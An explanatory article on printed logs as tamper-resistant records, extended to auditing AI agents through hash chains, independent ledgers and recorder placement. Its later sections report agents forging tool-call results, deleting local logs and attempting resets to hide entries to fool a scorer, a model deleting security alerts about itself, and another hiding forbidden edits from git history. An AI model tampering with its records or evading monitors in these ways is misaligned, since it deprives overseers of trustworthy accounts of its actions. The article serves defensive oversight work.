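# Printing system logs line by line as a tamper-resistant record of AI agent activity

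## What printed logs are and why administrators used them

A printed log is a record of events on a computer, printed on paper line by line as they happen. System administrators kept such logs in the 1980s and 1990s because an intruder who had taken over a computer could rewrite any file on it but could not erase a page already printed in another room. Printed logs could also be used to record the activity of AI agents, meaning AI models that act by issuing commands or calling tools, often for hours without a person approving each step.

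Suppose a company sets an agent to free up space on a server, and at 14:02 the agent deletes a directory that turns out to hold the only backups from March. A program called the harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the record of the run as well. In this case it adds a line to a file:

```
14:02:11  agent-7  ran: rm -r /srv/backups/march
```

The file is a log, a time-ordered list of entries that each describe one event. A log's sink is the place where its entries end up. Here the sink is a file on the same server, and the agent's account has permission to write to it, so the agent could remove the line with a second command no harder than the first. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents running on a local machine can delete or rewrite the records of their own runs.

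The transcript of an agent's run is a fuller record than the log, since it includes messages, tool calls, tool results and sometimes the model's reasoning, but it is just as exposed to tampering if the agent can write to the file that holds it. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to contain its commands, does not protect the log if the log is in the sandbox too. Printing protects the lines already on paper because no command can erase them.

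Printing a log makes it tamper-resistant, or hard to alter, because changing a printed line requires physical access to the paper. A tamper-evident record can be altered, but not without leaving a sign, such as the gap in the numbers when someone tears a slip from a numbered receipt book. Both terms concern integrity, which means that entries have not changed since they were written. Completeness means that every event that belongs in the log is there, so if an agent ran forty commands, the log has forty lines. Printing does a lot to protect integrity but nothing to ensure completeness, because a printer prints only the lines that reach it.

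### Stoll's printers at Berkeley

Administrators in the 1990s had in mind the case of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a California research institute that did no classified work. In August 1986, an accounting program there failed to balance its books because someone had added an account with no billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) reports that the staff removed the account, then noticed somebody acting as a system manager and trying to modify the accounting records. They put line printers and recorders on all the incoming ports. Within a few days the intruder was back, and a printer recorded every key he pressed, including how he used a text editor bug to give himself a system manager's privileges.

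Instead of shutting the intruder out, Stoll and his colleagues watched him for the next ten months as he attacked about 450 computers and got into more than 30. Once they knew which set of ports he came in by, they recorded the traffic there in both directions and caught virtually all of his sessions, on a printer or the floppy disk of a nearby computer. The printouts showed his targets, his search words and the passwords he chose. By comparing printouts from different dates, they could follow him as he learned his way around a new system. The printouts did not identify him, so Stoll also needed telephone traces and a set of bogus files about missile defence, which kept the intruder reading for more than an hour while technicians traced the call.

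The printers produced a good record because they were attached to the lines leading into the computer, so the computer under attack had no part in writing it. This mattered because the intruder disabled accounting and audit trails wherever he could, checked who was logged in, and searched the staff's e-mail for any hint that they had noticed him. Stoll argued that a monitor inside the operating system would have used up computing resources, needed privileged software that might open new security holes, and revealed the monitoring. A monitor on the line was invisible even to someone with full privileges. The laboratory's own accounting records were less reliable and misled the investigators at first, because the system clocks had drifted by several minutes.

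The Berkeley case is strong evidence for using a separate recorder that whoever is being watched cannot control. It is weaker evidence for printing, because some of the sessions were recorded on floppy disk, and those records were just as useful. Most of the advice that administrators later followed was for a printer that gets its lines from the computer's own logging program, so the printout has the same errors and omissions as that program's output.

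### One line of configuration

On Unix systems the arrangement cost almost nothing to set up. Most of them came with syslog, a background program that collects messages from other programs and sends them on. Each message carries a facility, meaning the part of the system it came from (`auth` for logins and passwords, `mail`, `kern` for the kernel), and a priority, from `debug` up to `emerg`. The administrator keeps a configuration file in which each line pairs a selection of messages with a destination. The destination can be a file, a user's screen, another computer or a device, and a printer plugged into a terminal port counts as a device. Garfinkel, Spafford and Schwartz (2003), in *Practical UNIX and Internet Security*, gave the whole set-up in one line:

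```
auth.*                 /dev/ttya
```

The left side selects every message from the authorization system, such as a report of an invalid password, whatever its priority. The right side names the port that the printer is on. (On older versions the gap had to be a tab. With spaces the line looked the same and did not work.)

That was the book's third edition, and its first two authors had been giving the same advice since the 1990s. They wanted the printer used only for logs. They preferred a dot-matrix printer, which strikes pins against an inked ribbon and shows each line as it arrives, to a laser printer, which doesn't print until it has a whole page. The latest entries are usually the ones that matter most during a break-in, and with a laser printer they may still be in the machine's memory.

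Garfinkel and colleagues thought printed logs were a very good idea for a site that suspected regular visits from intruders. An intruder can erase log files over the network but has to break into the building to tamper with a printout. Printing protects only the lines already on paper, because someone with superuser rights, which give full control of a Unix machine, can stop further printing by deleting the configuration line that sends logs to the printer. A site with no other copy also loses its log if the printer jams, the ribbon breaks or somebody takes the printout, so it was sensible to keep the log file as well.

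The recipe passed into guides for Linux with little change. The Linux Documentation Project's *Physical hard copies of all-important logs* selects more kinds of message and names the printer device directly:

```
authpriv.*;mail.*;local7.*;auth.*;daemon.info /dev/lp0
```

This setup sends records of logins, mail, boot messages and remote connections to a continuous-feed printer. The guide's claim that an intruder "can do nothing" against such a printer is too strong, for the reason just given. The guide also allows the printer to be attached to another machine on the local network, which is convenient but adds its own risks.

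### Paper or a second computer

In June 1996, some administrators on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security holes, questioned whether paper was the right material for logs. Paul Leyland, at Oxford, had started the discussion by recommending a write-only logger, which he thought should be widely used but was "hardly ever implemented". He meant a device that no connected computer could read back, and from which nothing could be deleted except by physically removing it. Printers were the only such device he knew to be readily available. He ruled out recordable CDs because existing data on them was too easy to overwrite.

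Brooks (1996), in *Re: Write-only devices*, objected that Leyland had conflated a log nobody can read, which hides its contents from an intruder, with a log nobody can delete from, which preserves the evidence. Brooks called the second property write-once and considered it the important one. Leyland (1996) replied in the same thread that write-once was "undeniably important" but still defended unreadability, arguing that intruders make more mistakes when they do not know what is being recorded. Leyland's argument also applies to AI agents, since an agent that can read its own log can learn what the log leaves out.

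As an alternative to the printer, Lewis (1996) proposed a cheap personal computer that read lines from its serial port and saved them to disk. Its only outside connections would be the serial cable and the power cord, so the machine sending the log could not read or overwrite the saved entries, which met Leyland's own definition. Lewis also imagined a floppy-disk duplicator that would eject each disk when full so that somebody could write-protect it by hand.

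Leyland summed up his objection as complexity. Cheap nine-pin printers were "simple, reliable and understandable", while Linux machines went wrong more often and in mysterious ways. People could also read paper without any equipment. He thought police, lawyers and juries tended, "rightly or wrongly", to trust it more than magnetic records, though he cited no cases. He would accept a logging computer only if its file could not be read remotely, it was not on a network, and the wire carrying data out of it was cut, so that its cable only brought data in. Brooks, by contrast, had thought most sites could make a logging machine secure enough to put on the network.

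Jeremy (1996) agreed that printers were cheap and understandable but disputed that they were "reliable". In his experience, the ribbon or paper ran out, the feed jammed and tore the sheet, and the print head snagged on a fold. He also listed two faults that are worse than a stoppage because the printer appears to keep working. A creased ribbon produces white text on white paper, and badly stacked paper can leave a black rectangle where the text should be. Printers were also slow, which made them easier to swamp with junk. Bauer (1996) answered that heavy-duty line printers avoided many of these problems, and quoted a manufacturer's figures for models that printed from 475 to 1,200 lines a minute. These models weighed about 100 kilograms and were not cheap, which partly weakens Leyland's case for the simple printer.

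The argument resumed that winter on an intrusion detection list. BlackHeart (1996), in *RE: Signs of an Intruder*, suggested printing a record of every connection, since intruders may alter a log but would find it hard to roll back the paper. Most replies were about reading and storing the printouts. Mike Kienenberger, of the Arctic Region Supercomputing Center, warned of "data overkill", with no way to condense the information in a reasonable time. Hubbard (1996) had already pointed out that a script can search a file. Venz (1996) considered paper very safe because of Stoll's book about the Berkeley case, but recalled from the same book that Stoll's printers had jammed, and wondered how much paper a large internet provider would use.

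Valverde (1996) made the fullest case against paper. It cost money, could run out at a critical moment and took up a lot of space, and searching a hundred kilograms of it for signs of an intruder was tedious. It was also hard to copy, so a fire just before a trial could destroy all the evidence. A personal computer on the same serial line was equally out of an intruder's reach, and its owner could make as many backups as needed and take them home or to court. If a judge insisted on paper, the owner could print the file then. These arguments are persuasive, but Valverde's further claim that encrypting the disk would stop anyone with physical access from changing the log is less so. Encryption keeps people from reading a file, but a person who gets the key can decrypt the entries, edit them and encrypt them again.

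Chippindale (1996), at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also favoured a dedicated machine on a serial port, and addressed flooding. An intruder who noticed the logging could flood a disk or a printer with junk, but a computer, unlike a printer, could filter it out. Chippindale did not mention that a filter discards lines, or that an intruder who works out its rule can make real entries look like junk. Stromberg (1996) preferred an old workstation with every network service except syslog shut down. This is easier to set up than a special cable, but it puts the logger back on the network, where Leyland did not want it.

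In June, a poster who signed as der Mouse (1996) had proposed joining three serial connectors so that the sending pin of the computer that produced the log drove the receiving pins of both a printer and a logging machine. Both would receive every line simultaneously. The administrator could search the copy on disk and would still have paper for a court that refused magnetic records. Stoll had used the same property of serial lines at Berkeley, where he noted how easily one line could feed several receivers.

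The double connection settles most of the disagreement, because the printer no longer has to be searchable and the computer no longer has to be fully trusted. neill (1996) added that keeping more than one record lets an administrator check each against the other. With der Mouse's wiring, this check would expose a jam, a disk fault or a later edit to the file, but not a false line, since both copies come from one pin and would both contain it. Der Mouse also conceded that paper, though harder than a disk to alter afterwards, is just as easy to fake from scratch.

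These were the opinions of working administrators, and nobody on either list gave failure rates or a count of cases won and lost. *Site Security Handbook* (Fraser, 1997), a guide published the next year by the internet's standards body, compared an ordinary file, a write-once device such as a CD-ROM, and a line printer without recommending one over the others. The file was the easiest to set up and the least reliable. The printer suited systems that needed a permanent and immediate log, but someone had to keep it supplied with paper, read the output by eye and store it.

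### What remains of the practice

Log printers seem to have fallen out of ordinary use without anyone refuting the case for them. A late example appears in *Replacing console printer* (2006), a question on a Hewlett-Packard support forum. The writer's site had a line printer that recorded everything shown on a Unix server's console, and the site wanted to remove it and "use a log file instead". The file would have been on the same server, and none of the three replies mentioned that anyone who took over the server could have edited it.

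Printing logs is an old practice, but no AI developer is known to print the logs of its agents, and nobody has published results from trying it. Current advice for agents is about digital records. In *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls for audit trails that are "immutable and tamper-evident" and that staff can query. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposed a standard format in which each record has fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action and its outcome. The records form a hash chain, in which each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, a short code computed from that record that changes if any part of it changes. The proposal is one person's draft, revised by Sharif in August 2026, and no standards body has adopted it. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, reported on an open-source tool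 that also chains its records, so that a company selling an agent can run the log while its customer checks that nobody has edited it.

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident. In the case of the March backups, an agent with write access could still delete the 14:02 line from a chained file. Someone checking the chain would find it broken at that point but wouldn't learn what the line had said, whereas they could still read the line in a printed log.

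## Changing past entries when the agent has file access

If the harness in the March example had also sent its 14:02 line to a printer, the agent could still have deleted the line from the file but not from the paper. This is the only thing that printing clearly guarantees, and it holds regardless of which account the agent uses, how good it is at breaking into computers, or how badly the server is configured.

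The guarantee applies only once a line is on paper. Lines still in the print queue are data, and an agent with enough access can delete them. There is also a small exception after printing. Some printers accept a command to wind the paper back, or to return to the start of a line without moving down, so whoever controls the machine that sends data to the printer could print over a recent line. Overprinting only adds ink, so a blacked-out line would give anyone reading the log good reason to investigate.

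Digital files can come fairly close to this, depending on their Unix file permissions, whether they have the append-only attribute, and who can change these settings.

### File permissions and append-only files

On a Unix system every file belongs to an account and carries a short record of who may read it and who may write to it. A listing of the agent's log might look like this:

```
-rw-r-----  1 logger  audit  48211 Apr 14 14:02  agent-7.log
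```

The owner is an account called `logger`, which only the logging program uses. After the initial dash, the characters on the left come in groups of three. The owner may read and write (`rw-`), members of the group `audit` may read (`r--`), and everyone else may do neither (`---`). If the agent has its own account outside the `audit` group, it can't read or change the log. The agent's actions still end up in the file because the harness passes its messages to the logging program.

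Write permission covers the whole log file, so an account that can add a line can also remove one. The permissions of the directory that holds the file determine who can delete it, so `logger` has to control the directory too.

A bigger weakness is that many agents don't have their own user account. A coding assistant on a laptop and its harness usually both run under the account of the person who started them. The agent's commands can then write to any file the harness can, including the log. This fits what Qin and colleagues found when they tested whether agents on a local machine could rewrite their own records.

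A harness can have its own rules about which files the agent may touch, but they stop working if something takes over the program that enforces them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used general-purpose agents. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so anything that took over the text processing could also get past the file rules. Written instructions are even weaker because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, the text files in which these agents keep their guidance only influence what the model produces, and later text can override them. Telling an agent to leave the log alone therefore doesn't protect the log as well as a file permission does.

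Linux has a stricter setting, which an administrator applies with one command:

```
chattr +a agent-7.log
```

According to the command's manual page, *chattr(1)*, programs can open a file with the `a` attribute for writing only in append mode, so every new line goes at the end. Even the `logger` account can no longer overwrite the 14:02 line, delete the file or rename it. Not every file system supports the attribute, but on those that do, the file is write-once for ordinary accounts.

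The append-only attribute does not stop an administrator from changing past entries. According to the manual page for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, the append-only rule applies even to the superuser. However, a process with a particular privilege can remove the attribute, and the superuser normally has that privilege. To delete the 14:02 line, an administrator would only have to remove the attribute, edit the file and restore the attribute. The file would then look the same as before, except for the missing line.

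Operators can make the attribute harder to remove. Linux divides the superuser's power into a few dozen separate privileges, so an operator can set up a sandbox whose superuser lacks the privilege needed to remove it. Some BSD operating systems can refuse to lift the attribute until the machine restarts. Someone who controls the computer running the sandbox, or who can restart the machine with different settings, can still remove the attribute.

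### Three levels of access

What an agent can do to its log depends on which machines it controls. The table covers three cases. In each case, past entries are those the logging program recorded before the agent gained access, and future lines are those that come after.

| What the agent controls | Past digital entries | Lines already on paper | Future lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in its sandbox only | It can change a log kept inside the sandbox, but not one kept outside | It cannot change them | It can stop or falsify lines that programs in the sandbox produce, but not lines that the harness writes from outside |
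| The machine that runs the logging program, with administrator rights | It can change every entry on that machine, including entries in append-only files | It cannot change them | It can stop, reword or invent lines before they reach the printer |
| The machine that feeds the printer | It can change whatever that machine stores, including lines waiting to print, but not a log on another computer | It cannot erase them, though on some printers it could print over a recent line | It can hold back, reword or invent anything that goes to the printer |

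Developers intend their agents to stay in the sandbox. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, describes the default sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent. On a user's own computer, the sandbox lets the agent edit files only in the current workspace, meaning the project it is working on. The agent can therefore edit a log inside the workspace but not one outside it. If the user approves a command to run outside the sandbox with full access, that command can change logs outside the workspace too.

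If the sandbox holds and the harness keeps its log outside, a printer adds little, because the agent cannot change the digital copy anyway. Printing protects the record if the sandbox fails, as some do. In outside tests described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model was very good at escaping from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Earlier versions also edited files they had no permission to edit during Anthropic's own use. An agent may therefore move from the first row of the table to the second within a day.

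An agent with administrator rights on the logging machine can rewrite the whole digital log there. However, if it had to break in to get those rights, it did so by running commands, and a printer that received each command as it ran would have printed the attempt before it succeeded. The printout is reliable up to the takeover and doubtful after it, but nothing on the page marks when the takeover happened, since the agent could keep sending ordinary lines.

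Some agents have administrator rights from the start because their job is to maintain the server. Every printed line then passes through a machine the agent controls, so the printout has no reliable section from before the agent gained control. Printing would still prevent the agent from changing an entry later, for example after learning that the backups it had deleted were the only copies, but it could not prevent the agent from falsifying the entry before it was printed.

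The one-line recipe for syslog uses a single computer to run the logging program and feed the printer, so an agent that takes over that computer controls both. A site can separate the two jobs by attaching the printer to a second computer. An agent that controls only the second computer can decide what gets printed from then on but cannot change the log file on the server, and an administrator can compare the file with the paper. A line that is missing only from the file suggests that somebody edited the file, while a line that is missing only from the paper suggests a fault or interference in the printing. An agent that controlled both computers could make all future lines match, but it could not remove earlier lines from the paper.

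### Altered transcripts in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence of agents trying to change their own records comes from July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving it got in. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on an improvised message board. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

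METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

Many agents had a reason to change their transcripts. Some tasks could not be solved through the specified flaw, and the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without breaking in. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found that at least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The figure was about 50% under looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. In the cases that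 METR saw, the stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

An agent that could falsify future transcript entries could stage a convincing capture of the flag. But the transcript would still show that the agent had already seen the flag by the forbidden route, and only a change to past entries could hide that. Agents tried to do both for several days. By July 13, when the period that METR investigated ended, they had made real progress only with future entries.

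Agents produced false tool calls, in which the transcript showed a command or a result that did not match what had happened. METR found clear evidence of them in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, the recorded command should have returned REAL, but the transcript shows SPOOFTEST. At first, agents could only add false text in front of a genuine result. From July 11 they could suppress the genuine result, and later that day they could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran.

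All the false tool calls that METR found were small, obvious experiments. The true number of false calls is probably somewhat higher, because the AI model that searched the transcripts for METR missed several known cases, and METR could not rule out subtler forgeries. The technique also had a limit that matters for any log, because an agent had to prepare the deception with commands that the transcript recorded correctly. The transcript therefore showed the preparations even where it was wrong about what followed. A printer fed from these transcripts would have printed SPOOFTEST just as it would have printed REAL, but it would also have printed the preparations.

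METR found no case in which an agent had changed a past entry in the authoritative transcript, and no partial success that came close to the false tool calls. Agents commonly edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, the isolated environments in which their commands ran. This did not affect the transcripts that METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. The agents usually recognised the difference. One agent's reasoning described the local log as "Not source of truth", and another deleted some local files anyway in case it helped.

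A lack of administrator rights does not explain this. According to OpenAI's own account of the incident, published on the same day as METR's, two agents separately gained superuser access on July 9 to the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. METR found that agents could replace part of the system that carried out their tool calls, which is how false results got into the transcripts. The entries already recorded seem to have been somewhere that this access did not reach. The incident is therefore good evidence for keeping the record on a system that the agent does not control, as Stoll did at Berkeley, but it does not show that paper was needed, since a digital copy out of the agents' reach apparently did the same job up to July 13.

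METR's conclusion has a caveat because an agent that managed to reset its container could have erased the evidence of doing so. A reset returned the container to an earlier state and wiped the recent part of the agent's transcript, along with its memory of that period. Some agents tried to trigger resets, and at least one considered doing so to remove incriminating entries. METR saw no evidence that any of them succeeded, and their long history of failures made it fairly confident that none had.

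Resets also removed entries without any agent planning it. METR estimated that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board was lost this way. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages from the board back to the transcripts and found that two had clearly come from a stretch that a reset had wiped. The same agent had written both. It later found some of its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

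Those messages survived because the board was outside the container, and a printer would have protected the whole transcript in the same way. If the harness had printed each entry as it occurred, the printout would have included the lost stretch and whatever the agent did after the reset. This is the clearest benefit printing could have brought in the period METR studied. It depends on printing during the run, because a printout of the finished transcript would have had the same gap.

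A printed log might have been more useful after July 13. OpenAI reported that on July 19 agents gained superuser access to one of the computers underlying its research systems, and then administrator rights over a cluster, a group of computers managed together. METR had no transcripts from that period and could not rule out that agents had altered past entries by then. Agents might also have altered the message board. METR saw them try and fail to edit or delete messages, but OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much, partly because they had little reason to. A printout from July 8 would have made that judgement unnecessary for the first evening's messages.

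### Deleted alerts and a hidden change

In the Hugging Face incident, agents managed to change past entries only in logs that didn't matter. But in an earlier test, GPT-5.3-Codex deleted entries from the record that the defences were using. OpenAI ran the test in an emulated network before releasing the model in February 2026. In one exercise, the model had to reach a flag while evading the network's defences, which raised alerts about suspicious activity and would temporarily lock the model out if it set off too many alerts at once.

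The model set off so many alerts that it was blocked from finishing the exercise when it reached the flag. It then got into the central system that collected the alerts, deleted them and retrieved the flag. OpenAI had not meant this to be possible and fixed the flaw. The model kept trying similar things without success, and it ultimately failed the exercise. The episode is strong evidence that a model can erase alerts about itself, but much weaker evidence that it would do so during ordinary work, because here it was cast as an attacker and told to evade detection.

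A printed copy of the alerts would have helped an investigator a good deal. Every alert printed before the deletion would still have been readable, and comparing the printout with the empty alert system would have revealed the deletion. Printing would not have protected the flag, because the exercise used the digital alerts to block the model, and the model got through once they were gone. An automatic defence needs a record that a program can read, so a printout could have helped stop the model in time only if someone with the authority to shut the exercise down had been watching the printer.

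Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took further steps to keep those edits from appearing in the git history. Git is a program that records each saved change to the files in a software project, along with its author and date.

Anthropic reported that in internal testing, early versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to conceal it, in under 0.001% of interactions. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, and it found no clear case in the final version of the model. Anthropic added that the rate might be higher in other kinds of use. These figures suggest that a company running a handful of agents is far more likely to consult the log because of an ordinary mistake, such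 as deleting the wrong backups, than because of a cover-up.

Printing the git history line by line would not have exposed the hidden edits. The model kept the entry from appearing in the history at all, rather than removing it afterward, so there would have been nothing to print.

A printed log of the agent's commands would have been more useful, because a harness could record both the edits and the actions taken to hide them. But a digital transcript would have shown the same commands, and Anthropic's monitoring found its clear cases of concealment by searching transcripts. Paper would have made a difference only if the model had also altered the transcript.

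## Missing and false entries: who writes the log

A printer reproduces whatever lines it receives, so a printed log is only as accurate as the program that writes it. Suppose the agent in the March example had put its deletion command inside a script. The harness would then have logged this:

```
14:02:11  agent-7  ran: ./tidy.sh
```

The line is true and no command could erase it from the paper, but it doesn't mention the backups. If a fault in the harness had dropped the line, the printout would have shown no gap. If the harness had written `ran: ls` instead, that false entry would have been just as permanent.

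### Gaps in ordinary transcripts

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether someone who was not present for an agent's run can check the transcript the harness leaves behind. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight recreated failures in real products, and six came from a standard collection of bugs in open-source software. Each harness attempted each task twice per model, with a limit of seven minutes per attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 and then DeepSeek V4 Pro were tested on all five harnesses, for 140 runs each, and GPT-5.5 on three, for 84 runs.

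One of the harnesses, SWE-agent, left some exchanges out of its transcripts although nobody had tampered with it. It accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, or a call with an argument that SWE-agent doesn't allow, the harness rejected the reply and asked for another, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, transcripts from 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and 37 of the model's 412 calls were missing.

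SWE-agent had refused nearly all the missing calls, so most of the commands missing from the transcript never ran. An investigator might still need them. If a model sent a command to delete its alerts alongside another command, the transcript would not show the attempt.

Across 365 unaltered transcripts from the five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 with missing or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. Most of the harnesses therefore kept fairly good transcripts, but a transcript with missing entries looks just like a complete one.

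Dai and colleagues also had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that. A second model, from another company, also found no such record, and people checked only the one verdict the two models disagreed on. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

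To test whether a hash chain would help, the researchers added one to a harness called aider and then made aider write false transcripts. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed it from the false entries.

### How often readers notice

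Dai and colleagues gave transcripts to three models and a group of human volunteers. The models were much worse at noticing that a transcript was false than at working out what had been wrong with the code. They named the fault in 74% to 91% of the first 140 runs when they had the transcript, and in at most 17% when they had only the finished code.

For this second test, the researchers removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each of 115 transcripts. Every reader judged both altered copies and originals without knowing which was which.

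| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations partly because it was quick to call any transcript altered. The researchers made the test hard by refining their alterations over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer pick out the altered copy significantly more often than chance when shown it side by side with the original. The human readers were volunteers who knew the researchers, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a professional investigator would detect a clumsy forgery.

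Omissions were especially hard to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether aider's transcripts were faithful, and neither could reliably tell. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 transcripts with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

The invented paragraph was easier to detect because it described a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the transcript. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 of those transcripts as doubtful, and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when asked only what the agent had done, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report every time. Similarly, a person checking a printout for forgeries may catch an invented line that doesn't fit the others, but a missing line leaves them no evidence to check.

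### A second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second recorder outside the control of the agent and its harness, whose records could be compared with those the agent and harness produced. It had two parts. One was a proxy, a program that passed messages between the harness and the model and kept a copy. The other logged every process that started in the sandbox and every file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger that the harness could not alter.

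A program then compared the ledger with the transcript. If a message was only in the ledger, the harness had left it out of the transcript, and if it was only in the transcript, somebody had invented or reworded it.

The runs with GPT-5.5 gave the strongest evidence because the researchers fixed the comparison rules beforehand. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered transcripts and found no false entries in the 84 clean ones. It also correctly reported missing entries in 15 of those 84, where SWE-agent itself had dropped tool calls. When the researchers compared each clean transcript with the ledger of a different task, the rules flagged every one, so they were not simply too lax to find anything.

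In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations in the DeepSeek runs, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals under the exemptions the researchers had chosen beforehand. The number of flagged originals fell to one only after they added exemptions for harmless differences they had found in those same transcripts.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add one undetectable false entry to each of 100 transcripts. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same transcript succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the ledger contained the text, not how many times. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers repaired a stricter version of the rules, which then caught all of the next 50 but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean transcripts from one harness.

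The hardest case is a harness that gives the model the same false information it puts in the transcript. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failed test's output to a pass before either the model or the transcript received it. The proxy recorded the false result because that was what the harness sent. The other recorder had logged the test program's exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes to indicate success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed test to disguise, and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

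The ledger also has gaps. It cannot check the prompts that the harness writes, because no other program records how they are written. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy never receives it. One of the two alterations that the comparison missed changed FAILED to PASSED in such an output. The exit code can expose a change like this, but it doesn't preserve the original text. The tasks were also much shorter than the hours-long runs that companies use agents for, and the tests covered harnesses that wrote false entries, not agents that broke into the recorder.

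Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against copies kept by the company that provided GPT-5.5, and all 708 calls matched exactly. In later runs with two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. A company that runs agents on its own model has no outside provider to supply copies. A printout made as the ledger grew and kept by somebody else could serve as an outside copy of the entries already printed.

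### Why integrity does not establish completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no protection applied to a log's entries can show that the log is complete, so the failure of aider's hash chain was not due to a flaw in that particular chain.

The proof compares two possible histories, which Zhao and colleagues call worlds. Suppose a firm claims that its agent sends external emails only with approval, and the agent writes its own log. In the first world, the agent sends emails A and B, both approved. In the second, it also sends email C without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log lists A and B in both worlds.

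An auditor who has only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both worlds. Accepting the claim would be wrong in the second world and rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so the only verdict that is correct in both is that the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the claim is true.

Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because the agent's software computes them from the same entries, A and B, in both worlds. A printer fed from the log would also print the same two lines. Numbering the entries doesn't help either. It can reveal that an entry was removed, but an action that was never logged leaves no gap in the numbers, just as a sale leaves no gap in a receipt book if nobody wrote a receipt.

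The proof assumes that the agent could send the extra email without changing any record outside the agent's control. That assumption fails if every external email must pass through a mail gateway that keeps its own log, because that log would include C.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A firm's agent has a signed, hash-chained log that passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log didn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which, the firm would need another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it.

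One email that demonstrably lacked approval disproves the firm's claim, but confirming it requires evidence that the records cover every email. Likewise, a printed line from a reliable recorder can show that an agent took an action, but the lack of a line cannot rule that action out.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a tamper-evident recorder for agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. They list completeness as a "non-goal" because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. They suggest sending tool calls through hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this. It would make a bypass harder, though they note that it would still not guarantee completeness.

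### Three places for a recorder

An independent recorder can sit between the harness and the model, in the operating system that runs the agent's commands, or at the point where traffic leaves the network. Suppose `tidy.sh` deletes the March backups and then uploads a list of the server's files to an outside website over an encrypted connection. A recorder in each of these places would log something quite different.

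| Recording point | What it would record | What it would miss | What someone would have to control to falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between harness and model | The model's request to run `tidy.sh`, and the output that the harness returned | The deletion and the upload, unless the script's text or output passed through the proxy | The proxy for requests, but only the harness or the tools for results |
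| Operating system | The `rm` command, the directory it deleted, its exit code and the connection to the website | What the model was trying to do, and the contents of the upload | The core of the operating system, or the recorder's own program or settings |
| Network gateway | The time, destination and size of the upload | The script and the deletion | The gateway, or a route that avoids it |

The proxy between harness and model is the closest equivalent to Stoll's printers because it records traffic in both directions. It can run on a separate machine where the agent cannot execute commands. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it took about a millisecond per call.

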